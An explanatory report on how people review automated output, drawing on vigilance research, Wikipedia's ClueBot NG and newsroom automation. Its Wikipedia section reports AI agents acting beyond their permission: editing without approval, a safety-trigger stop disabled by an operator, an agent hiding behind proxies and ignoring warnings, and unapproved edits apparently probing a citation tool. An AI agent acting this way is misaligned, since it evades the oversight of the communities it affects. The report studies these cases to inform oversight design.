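Professional training doesn't remove the effect, since experimenters have found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed: making people wait before they could answer, showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, and splitting the image in half. Greying out an "approve" button for ten seconds is similar to the enforced wait that failed in the laboratory. Results for adding a second searcher are mixed.

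Misses caused by habit may be easier to fix. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get into the habit of pressing "absent" and do so before they have finished deciding. In laboratory tasks of this kind, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. A one-minute delay after approval, with a cancel button, would give the officer the same chance, but it wouldn't help with errors the officer never saw.

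### Sensitivity and willingness to object

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers can't tell harmful drafts from harmless ones, or that they can but rarely object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Suppose each draft makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Harmful drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some harmless drafts look odd and some harmful ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average levels of suspicion, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects.

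If both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, sensitivity can be calculated from the two rates that describe a gate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. An officer who catches 90 percent of harmful drafts and wrongly stops 20 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. If the officer becomes more reluctant to object but is just as good at telling the drafts apart, and now wrongly stops only 1 percent of harmless drafts, he or she catches only 42 percent of harmful ones.

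People seem to miss rare errors partly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says that low prevalence typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, which suggests this stricter criterion. When errors are rare, people also give up searching sooner if they find nothing.

What changes during a long watch is less clear. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which found that sensitivity falls in a wide variety of tasks. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion. Most people in these experiments raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further. The formula for d′ then gives a lower sensitivity even if their ability hasn't changed.

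Thomson's team asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in words for other creatures, which people mistook for targets often enough to measure. When the team compared responses to only these two kinds of words, people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no less able to tell the words apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that this reluctance can look like lost sensitivity, but think it goes too far to say that sensitivity never falls. They add that spells of not looking at all can also look like lost sensitivity.

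For the charity, the right fix depends on this distinction. If the officer can't tell pledged donations from received ones, they need to see the donation records beside the draft, which should raise sensitivity. If the officer thinks the total looks high but approves it because the issue is due out and they believe the agent is always right, they need an easier way to object.

### A thousand drafts, two of them harmful

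Suppose the charity's agent also writes posts and replies to subscribers, and the officer reviews 1,000 drafts, two of which would do harm. In the table, the officer's sensitivity stays at 2.12 and only the criterion changes.

| False-stop rate | Catch rate | Harmless drafts stopped | Harmful drafts that pass, on average | Chance that at least one harmful draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 200 | 0.2 | 19% |
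| 5% | 68% | 50 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 1% | 42% | 10 | 1.2 | 82% |

The top row is safest, but the officer has to stop 200 good drafts to catch one or two bad ones, and few offices would put up with that for long. The bottom row feels much more reasonable day to day, but it lets through more than half of the harmful drafts. If the officer did only as well as the game players with the rarest items, about 1.5 of the two harmful drafts would pass.

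The officer also learns very little from the job. At 20 drafts a working day, 1,000 drafts take ten weeks, so a harmful one arrives about once every five weeks. An officer in the bottom row would catch one about every twelve weeks. The officer hears nothing after approving a harmless draft, and may hear nothing after approving a harmful one either, or may get a complaint weeks later. But wrongly stopping a good draft has immediate consequences, because somebody has to rewrite it and the post goes out late. Nearly all the feedback therefore encourages the officer to approve more.

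The charity's manager can't learn much from the officer's record either, because an officer who approves everything unread still makes the right decision on 998 drafts out of 1,000.

An automatic filter that screens drafts before the officer sees them can make the officer more likely to miss the harmful ones that get through. If the agent produces 20 harmful drafts and the filter removes 18, far fewer reach the officer, which is a real gain. But the remaining two are now rare, and they are also the ones that were hardest for the filter to detect.

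### Automation bias and the recruiter experiment

The officer in the table judges each draft independently. In practice, the agent has already submitted the draft as ready to send, and a filter may have marked it as safe. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such output without checking it against other evidence. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes two kinds of error that result: errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's wrong advice.

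One review linked automation bias to complacency, which is most likely when other tasks compete for attention. Experts were susceptible as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. A charity's only communications officer would therefore be at risk of missing an agent's errors if they also had to answer the phone.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI makes people less careful. The 181 professional recruiters hired for the study each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a job that needed mathematical skill. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters received advice from a perfect predictor, an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, or no AI. They knew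 how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

The figures below add each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI. They leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | How often they followed the AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
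| None | – | 72% | – | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those without AI, and the number of clicks for more information did not differ significantly between the groups. So recruiters with the better AI did not make extra effort, but there is little sign that they made less effort than those without AI.

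The difference in accuracy is also less dramatic than the paper's title. The gap between 75 and 74 percent correct decisions could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on a ten-point measure that also counted their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with the better AI were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than those without AI. The tables therefore don't support the popular account in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

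The table also shows that human review can lower accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI were right 74 percent of the time, but they would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They rejected a lot of good advice, so "asleep at the wheel" describes them poorly.

Dell'Acqua explains the results with a model in which checking takes effort, and people check only when the AI's advice leaves them in enough doubt to make it worthwhile. They check everything if the AI is useless and have no need to check if it is perfect. Between these extremes, a more accurate AI can make the final decisions less accurate, because people check less while the AI still makes mistakes. The model assumes that a person who checks always gets the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification, and it is a large one here, since recruiters without AI were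 wrong 28 percent of the time. An officer with the donation records open probably fits the assumption better than a recruiter estimating numeracy from a CV.

The experiment doesn't reproduce the officer's hardest problem, because even the better AI made about 15 mistakes in every 100 recommendations. It also tested advice on a prediction, and no agent's action depended on the result. Still, the theory that people check less when checking rarely helps seems right. Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations may sometimes get better results from lower-quality AI. That would be a bad choice for the charity, because a worse agent would produce more harmful drafts and the officer would still miss some. The charity needs a way to give the officer more errors to find without putting subscribers at risk.

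### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports do roughly this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The TSA, the US airport security agency, says in *Threat Image Projection* that it uses these images every day to test its officers and keep them attentive. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that it had often been suggested for industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

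The best evidence supports using planted images to measure performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system was set to add a fake threat to 2.9 percent of bag images. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 planted images per screener gave a minimally reliable score, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

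There is less evidence that planted images make people better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But much of the performance data is secret, so outside researchers can't easily check the size of the benefit or which settings produce it.

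Becker's team tested the principle with students who searched for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in about one display in ten. Adding 50 displays with known targets raised detection of the real targets in all four experiments. In the last experiment, students found 74 percent of real targets with the extra displays and 69 percent without them, with no increase in false alarms. The extra displays helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common, but Becker's team still recommends feedback.

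The benefit depended heavily on what the team planted. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. In a later experiment with one letter planted four times as often as the other, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted more often, which explained the uneven benefit.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

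Planted items also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged about a third unrealistic, for example because the threat seemed to pass through another object or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but 8 percent of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

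A charity could copy the method by adding about 30 drafts with planted errors to every 1,000 real ones. The planted errors should cover each kind of harmful error, such as a pledged donation counted as received, a wrong recipient list or a photograph that identifies someone, because practice on one kind may not help with another. They should be as hard to spot as the agent's own errors, so the charity should copy them from real mistakes where possible.

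The charity could then estimate the catch rate, which it can't do from its ordinary log. If the officer caught 24 of the first 30 planted drafts, the estimate would be 80 percent, give or take about 14 percentage points. After 100 planted drafts, which would take about eight months at 20 drafts a day, the margin would shrink to about 8 points. The mailing tool must block every planted draft, because the officer will approve some of them.

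## Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most changes go live immediately. Volunteers check them afterwards, and since 2002 they have had help from bots, which are programs that make their own edits. The volunteers decide in public what each bot may do without asking. Wikipedia therefore has two decades of experience with the choice the food bank faces over its newsletter agent.

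Much of the checking is for vandalism, or deliberate damage such as replacing a section of an article with an obscenity. An edit filter blocks the most blatant cases before they appear, and bots undo others within seconds. Volunteers deal with the rest, often using software that flags suspicious edits.

### How ClueBot NG decides

ClueBot NG has patrolled the English-language Wikipedia since 2010. When it classifies an edit as vandalism, it restores the previous version of the article and posts a warning to whoever made the edit. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, because the bot acts and then informs people.

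The program turns each new edit into a set of numbers, such as how much more often its words appear in known vandalism than in good edits. A neural network, trained on edits that volunteers have labelled, combines these numbers into a score. The bot reverts an edit that scores above a threshold unless one of a few other checks prevents it. For example, the bot won't revert the same person on the same article twice in a day, so anyone it reverts, whether a good editor or a vandal, can make the edit again.

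To set the threshold, the operators choose the highest false-stop rate they will accept. They then score labelled edits held out from training and place the threshold so that no more than that share of the good edits scores above it. According to its Wikipedia user page, *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism at its limit of 0.1 percent, and caught about 55 percent at an older limit of 0.25 percent.

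The table applies these figures to 1,000 edits, on the assumption that 100 of them are vandalism.

| False-stop rate | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left for people | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 55 | 45 | 2.3 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 60 | 0.9 | 1 in 45 |

The stricter setting leaves volunteers 15 more pieces of vandalism to find and prevents the bot from wrongly reverting one or two good edits, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Anyone who prefers it is therefore treating a wrongful revert as at least 11 times as bad as leaving one piece of vandalism to a volunteer.

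Both settings give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8 or 2.9, so the operators changed the bot's criterion but barely affected its ability to distinguish vandalism from legitimate edits. The hypothetical officer with a sensitivity of 2.12 would catch only about 17 percent of harmful drafts at a false-stop rate of 0.1 percent.

The user page also says that a threshold chosen for overall accuracy would classify over 90 percent of edits correctly. But if one edit in ten is vandalism, a program that never reverted anything would classify 90 percent correctly.

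### How a bot gets permission

Anyone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia files a public request. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, can then allow a limited trial, in which the bot makes real edits while other editors inspect them and comment. After the trial, the group decides whether the bot may continue, so supervision loosens in stages, as it does in a prescribing pilot in Utah. ClueBot NG's user page lists its operators, links to its approval, and has an emergency shut-off button. The page also has a request for administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, to block the bot if it malfunctions.

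ClueBot NG's operators first set the false-stop rate at 0.5 percent and soon halved it. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the public discussion of the bot's second trial, editors argued over whether 0.25 percent was still too high. Stepheng3, an editor who had reviewed hundreds of the bot's edits, calculated that 1 in 28 of its reverts was wrong, assuming that a tenth of all edits were malicious and that the bot caught 60 percent of those. At 2,500 reverts a day, the bot would be undoing about 90 good edits.

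Crispy1989, one of the bot's developers, replied that the bot reverted fewer than 1 in 400 good edits. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of the bot's reverts and the second is a share of all good edits. Another editor, Peter Karlsen, argued that people judge a human patroller by the share of reverts that are wrong, and that a skilled patroller would have a much lower error rate than the bot on this measure. Someone else guessed that their own error rate was higher than the bot's. Nobody in the discussion had measured human patrollers' error rate, which would have been the most useful comparison.

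During the dispute, one user stopped the bot with the administrator shut-off, then undid this about a day later. Crispy1989 thought the bot needed to catch a large share of vandalism to save patrollers much time, but eventually raised the threshold to aim for the 0.1 percent that Karlsen had suggested.

The evidence for the new rate was thin at first. Crispy1989 had warned that the test set was too small to calculate the threshold accurately. The bot wrongly reverted none of the 963 good edits in that set, and Crispy1989 concluded that the false-stop rate should be about 0.1 percent. But a bot with a true rate of 0.3 percent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on the same number of edits, so the result couldn't rule out a rate higher than the one the critics had objected to. The food bank's agent, with 980 harmless external actions a year, would need several years of labelled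 records to check a setting this strict.

Public review also revealed faults that a single error rate would not show. An editor once removed some vandalism and the bot restored it, leaving the words "donkey balls" in place of a section of the article. Karlsen proposed that the bot score the version it was about to restore as if another user had written it, and not restore it if it looked like vandalism. This seems a sensible check for any agent that changes a live page, because the result of an action can be easier to judge than the reason for it.

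### The vandalism left to people

ClueBot NG leaves edits below the threshold in place. Volunteers can find vandalism among them by watching the list of recent changes, following particular articles, or using a tool such as Huggle. Huggle shows a person a queue of suspect edits, and the person decides whether to revert each one.

If a person reviews each edit before it is reverted, a tool can use a much lower threshold than a bot. Karlsen suggested adding ClueBot NG's scores to Huggle and letting each user choose a threshold. Crispy1989 saw limited benefit in this because the bot was meant to be a first line of defence. Later work on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, makes Karlsen's proposal look better. Researchers developed a classifier that could catch 89 percent of vandalism while cutting patrollers' workload by 98 percent. Even with that reduction, it could flag far more harmless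 edits than a bot could safely revert.

Ranking saves people time and probably also helps them notice vandalism. Even if more than half of the edits in Huggle's queue were harmless, as Karlsen guessed, vandalism would be several times as common there as among edits in general. The baggage-screening experiments suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The bot does little to make vandalism rare. If 100 of every 1,000 edits are bad and the bot removes 40 of them, the share of bad edits falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The food bank's filter, by contrast, removed 18 of 20 harmful drafts.

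ClueBot NG went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*. During the outages, the time it took to revert an edit almost doubled across Wikipedia. Fewer edits were reverted at first, but other patrollers and bots eventually dealt with those that had been missed. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed, which matters because people may read a damaged article before someone repairs it.

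The outages also look like a mild case of the out-of-the-loop problem. The bot caught only about half of the vandalism, so volunteers had kept reverting the rest and were still practiced at it when the bot failed. They also had other software to help them. An officer who has handed every issue of the newsletter to an agent has neither the recent practice nor the other software.

### Why Wikipedia can let bots act alone

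Wikipedia can tolerate the bot's mistakes mainly because they are easy to undo. The site keeps earlier versions of each article, so anyone who notices a wrongful revert can restore the lost text in a few seconds. The bot also adds no new writing, so a wrongful revert usually returns an article to a version that was already public, whereas an agent that writes a paragraph can introduce a new error.

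Public records make the bot's mistakes easier to find. The bot leaves a score with each revert, and the edit appears in the article's history. *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that nearly every action by administrators also goes into a public log, which allowed a researcher to study two decades of blocks. Logs help only if people read them, and Wikipedia has an unusual number of people who do, including authors who follow their own articles and patrollers who inspect the bot's work out of curiosity or annoyance.

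If ClueBot NG had to ask before each revert, vandalism would also stay visible to readers until a volunteer answered, whereas a newsletter that waits for approval usually just arrives a little late. ClueBot NG would therefore be a poor model for sending the food bank's newsletter, but the food bank could reasonably copy it for abusive comments under its posts. A program could hide the comments, with a list from which the officer could restore any of them.

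The best argument against the bot is that a wrong revert can cause harm that restoring the text does not undo. Stepheng3 observed that most of the people it wrongly reverted were newcomers with fewer than ten edits. An experienced editor would not be bothered by the mistake, but a newcomer whose first edit vanished after three seconds might never come back. On Stepheng3's assumptions, even the stricter setting would revert about 36 good edits a day, or 13,000 a year, although the bot's further checks should reduce that number.

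*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, a 2013 study led by Halfaker, supports the worry. It identifies the strictness of Wikipedia's main quality control system, and the algorithmic tools used to reject contributions, as key causes of declining newcomer retention. The finding covers quality control as a whole, so it doesn't show how many people left because of ClueBot NG or whether they would have stayed if a person had reverted them instead. Crispy1989 correctly objected that nobody had proved that all wrongly reverted users leave, but the bot would do serious harm even if only a minority did.

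To limit the damage, the operators made the first warning gentler than later ones and had it explain how to report a mistake. But one user whose edit the bot had wrongly reverted found the text harsh and didn't realise they could redo the edit. They feared that trying again would make the bot treat them increasingly like a vandal, and found the reporting process so daunting that they gave up on it. Crispy1989 wanted to make it clearer that the bot would not revert the same edit twice, but didn't want vandals to know.

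One wrongful warning can also lead to another. Crispy1989 thought that an earlier vandalism warning had contributed to the revert of this user's edit. People who give up don't file complaints, so the operators were right to estimate their error rate from labelled edits rather than from reports. But that method counts a wrongful revert that annoys a veteran the same as one that drives a newcomer away.

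### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2025 and 2026

English Wikipedia has been much less willing to let AI agents write than to let bots revert vandalism. In November 2025 it adopted this guideline, reproduced in Willison (2025): "Large language models should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch." Large language models are the AI systems that generate text for chatbots and most agents.

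An account called TomWikiAssist tested the guideline in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account created several articles, including a competent summary of a forecasting project called Long Bets. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then posted that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model and running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. According to Gizmodo (2026), the agent wrote on its blog that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval.

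One editor stopped the agent from responding by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. Another editor then blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. When the agent later answered a question on its own talk page, an editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent then posted a complaint about the editor's conduct and lost access to its talk page too. A stop that the operator can disable is a weak safeguard. Wikipedia could enforce the account block itself, but the block did not keep the agent from writing about the dispute on other sites.

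On 20 March Wikipedia adopted a broader rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for copyediting and for translating articles from other language editions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after review, "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own" (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Reporters' Lab, 2026). This puts copyediting at roughly level 4, where the machine suggests and a person acts. Wikipedia therefore allows level 7 for undoing vandalism but not for writing articles.

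The difference is reasonable even though anyone can revert an article as easily as any other edit. A patroller can usually recognise an obscenity at a glance, but may need an hour with the sources to find a false claim in a fluent article. Until someone finds the claim, being able to revert it is of little use. An agent can also produce articles faster than volunteers can check them. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule and had blocked TomWikiAssist, told the Reporters' Lab that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

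However, enforcement depends on noticing the agent. Traditional bots are often easy to spot because they edit very quickly, but an agent can work at a human pace. According to ForkLog, Lebleu considered it fortunate that TomWikiAssist had operated openly. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles through residential proxies, which disguise where a connection comes from. Administrators blocked it after it ignored warnings.

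In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed belonged to OpenAI. The foundation said that the edits were not on pages general readers see and that almost all were tests, according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites.

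These edits did little visible harm, but they show that the approval system depends on operators disclosing their bots. ClueBot NG's operators asked for permission, published its error rates and gave Wikipedia a way to stop it. The people behind an undisclosed agent do none of this, and the foundation complained that its security staff and the volunteers then have to find and undo the edits.

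## Newsrooms that publish automated stories

Some newsrooms have let programs write for the public for more than a decade. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014. Six months later it was publishing most of them without an editor reading them first.

### Earnings reports at the Associated Press

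AP journalists used to write about 300 short stories every quarter on the results US companies reported. Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, the AP's announcement of the switch to automation, describes the new method. Zacks Investment Research supplies structured data, with each number in a labelled field such as revenue or profit, and software from Automated Insights turns the numbers into a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds.

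AP journalists wrote the templates and limited the vocabulary. Nieman Reports cites a headline saying that FedEx "falls short of" forecasts, a phrase from the AP's approved list. Lisa Gibbs, who led the AP's work on automation, told Depp in *AI Promising More, Better Reporting From AP* that the automated stories contain "zero artificial intelligence".

At first, people checked every story, and managing editor Lou Ferrara told Poynter (2014), "The tap isn't fully open yet." Testing turned up a fair number of errors, White reports in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, and the AP worked with both companies to prevent them from recurring. Business Insider's *America's oldest news agency wrote 10X more articles* reported that by January 2015 the AP was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, most of them fully automated. By 2018 it was producing about 3,700 a quarter, and staff made only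 spot checks. Reporters still covered about 100 companies themselves. On the ten-level scale, the AP had moved from level 5, where the machine waits for approval, to at least level 7.

The Tow Center's *Potentials*, part of a guide to automated journalism, reports Ferrara's statement that the share of earnings stories with errors fell from about 7 percent to about 1 percent. Most of the improvement came from software not mistyping or transposing digits. These are one executive's figures, so they are probably rough. If they are right, the number of faulty stories still rose, from about 21 a quarter to about 37, because the AP published 12 times as many earnings stories.

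Having an editor check all 3,700 stories would have taken about 308 hours a quarter, at five minutes a story. Volunteers in the baggage-screening experiment missed 30 percent of targets this rare. An editor who missed the same share would find about 26 of the 37 errors, or about one for every 12 hours of checking. This estimate is optimistic, because an editor who reads only the story can't see that a number was wrong in the data.

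Analysts at Zacks review company filings, share prices and press releases before any number reaches the AP's software, according to *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015). The AP automated the writing and publishing, but people were still involved in gathering the data, and the AP expected the remaining errors to come from that step. It estimated that automation saved the work of three full-time staff.

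Automated stories can also be wrong when the data is correct. In July 2015, one said that Netflix shares had fallen 71 percent since January, when their value had in fact more than doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, as Business Insider's *Humans* explains, and the software had no way of recognising the split, so it compared the price of a new share with the price of an old one. A share that doubles in value and then splits into seven trades at two sevenths of its starting price, a fall of 71 percent.

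Spot checks are unlikely to catch this kind of mistake. An editor who read a random 300 of the 3,700 stories would have had an 8 percent chance of picking the one about Netflix. The Tow Center recommends that software flag unusual results for an editor to review. A rule to hold any story with a price change above 50 percent would have held the Netflix story and probably few others.

### The Los Angeles Times earthquake bot

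The *Los Angeles Times* kept a human approval step in its own template system, Quakebot. When the US Geological Survey (USGS) issues an alert for an earthquake above a certain size, Quakebot puts the time, place and magnitude into a template and saves a draft. A staff member reviews the draft and publishes it with one click. CJR's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014) reports that an earthquake woke Quakebot's developer, Ken Schwencke, at 6:27 a.m. one day in March 2014, and the story was online at 6:30.

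Quakebot depends on one source, the USGS, which publishes most US alerts automatically. The agency explains in *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* that faster alerts are more likely to be wrong, and that stricter quality standards have kept it from releasing reports of real earthquakes. It therefore accepts some false alarms.

In May 2015, waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan reached sensors in Northern California, and the automatic system wrongly attributed them to local earthquakes. A seismologist quickly deleted the false reports, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers. Quakebot drafted stories about three earthquakes that had not happened, and the *Times* published all three. The Tow Center concludes that the editor trusted the algorithm and did not verify the reports.

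The editor could have checked the alerts in seconds against a USGS Twitter account that showed how many tweets a minute contained the word "earthquake". It showed none for the false alarms and 56 for the real earthquake off Japan. The editor needed evidence from another source because the draft matched the alert, so reading it more closely would not have helped.

A stranger error followed on 21 June 2017, when researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925. The USGS notification software misread the year as 2025 and emailed an alert at 4:49 p.m. The *Times* published a Quakebot story and a tweet reporting the earthquake as news. According to its log of updates, the paper had added by 4:55 p.m. that the report was wrong. The BBC reported in *California earthquake alarm sounded* that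 few other newsrooms reacted, because the alert gave a date eight years in the future.

Nobody has publicly established whether a person approved the story. A *Times* spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017), a site that covers journalistic errors, that "an editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published". This was the paper's rule, but the spokesperson did not say that an editor had reviewed this story. Gizmodo (2017) described the article as automatically published. The *Times* called its tweet "automated", so at least the tweet probably went out without approval.

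The two possibilities need different fixes. If an editor clicked "publish", the editor missed an impossible date, and the paper should have shown the alert's date and some independent evidence beside the button. If nobody clicked, the paper had a rule that its software did not enforce. A program that rejected alerts dated in the future would have prevented the error in either case.

A USGS official told iMediaEthics that a person would confirm such alerts in future. People make mistakes at this stage too. In March 2020 a USGS analyst accidentally released a false report of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in California while saving the data for a quality review.

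An editor at the *Times* still reviews Quakebot's articles, according to SCEC (2025), an earthquake research centre. Elsewhere, it is still common for automated stories to rely on alerts that can be wrong. In March 2026 the *Sacramento Bee* published several false earthquake reports from a bot that relied on USGS alerts the agency soon retracted, according to SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026).

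### Summaries written by language models

A templated story can be wrong when its data are wrong or when the template's writers did not foresee a case. A language model composes each sentence anew, so it can also produce a false statement from an accurate source.

In late 2024, an iPhone feature that condensed notifications turned a BBC headline into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing a US insurance executive, had shot himself. Other false alerts with the BBC's logo said that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet taken place and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay (Advanced Television, *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints*, 2025). Schwencke, who had built Quakebot, spotted a summary that turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". According to Willison (2024),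 the phone itself generated the summaries, so no editor could have read them before they appeared.

The BBC complained in December, and Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes the criticism that followed. A label would have left readers to check the summaries using only a one-line alert. On 16 January 2025, Apple announced that it would suspend the feature for news and entertainment apps. It kept summaries for other apps and added a warning that they might contain errors, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

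The BBC was in a worse position than a newsroom with a faulty bot. Its name was on the alerts, but it had not chosen the software and could not stop a false summary before it appeared.

Bloomberg, the financial news company, put AI summaries on its articles, and its journalists could remove them. It had to correct at least three dozen in the first three months of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly said that President Trump might announce car tariffs that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary wrongly said that the steelworkers' union opposed a mill owner's plans.

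According to The Washington Times (2025), Bloomberg replied that 99 percent of its summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared. The remaining share, about 1 percent, is similar to the AP's error rate for earnings stories, although the two organisations may well have counted differently. Bloomberg's journalists still let dozens of errors through, even though they could check each summary against the article on the same page, an advantage the AP's editors lacked.

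### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site *Ars Technica* published an article about an AI agent that had apparently attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, in a blog post. People wrote the article, which had two bylines, and the site had a written policy on AI. The article still attributed words to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written.

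Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of *Ars Technica*, confirmed in a note that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The site allows AI-generated material only if it labels the material clearly and presents it as a demonstration. "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here," Fisher wrote. The site withdrew the article and apologised to Shambaugh.

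Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, took responsibility. Edwards had been working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and got a paraphrase, which the article presented as Shambaugh's words. Edwards did not check the quotations against the blog, and said the co-author had no part in the error. *Ars Technica* later fired Edwards, according to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

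In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses instead that a chatbot made up plausible quotations because it could not open the blog, which blocks AI agents. Edwards's account is more likely to be right because it is first-hand, but both describe the same gap in checking. Shambaugh adds that *Ars Technica* never got in touch.

An editor reading the article had little reason to suspect the quotations, because they were fluent and fitted Shambaugh's views. Searching the blog for each quoted sentence would have shown in under a minute that the quotations weren't there. A program could run that search on every article and hold any with a quotation it couldn't find. *Ars Technica* already had a rule telling reporters to be careful, so this check would do more than another such rule.

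### What newsrooms allow without an editor

CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) observes that no common standard exists and that news organisations have to decide on their own rules. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the journalism institute Poynter, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish. It accepts unreviewed AI text in cases such as chatbot replies if the newsroom builds in safeguards, trains the tool on verified material and monitors it regularly. The exception is understandable because a chatbot writes each answer while the reader waits, which leaves little time for review.

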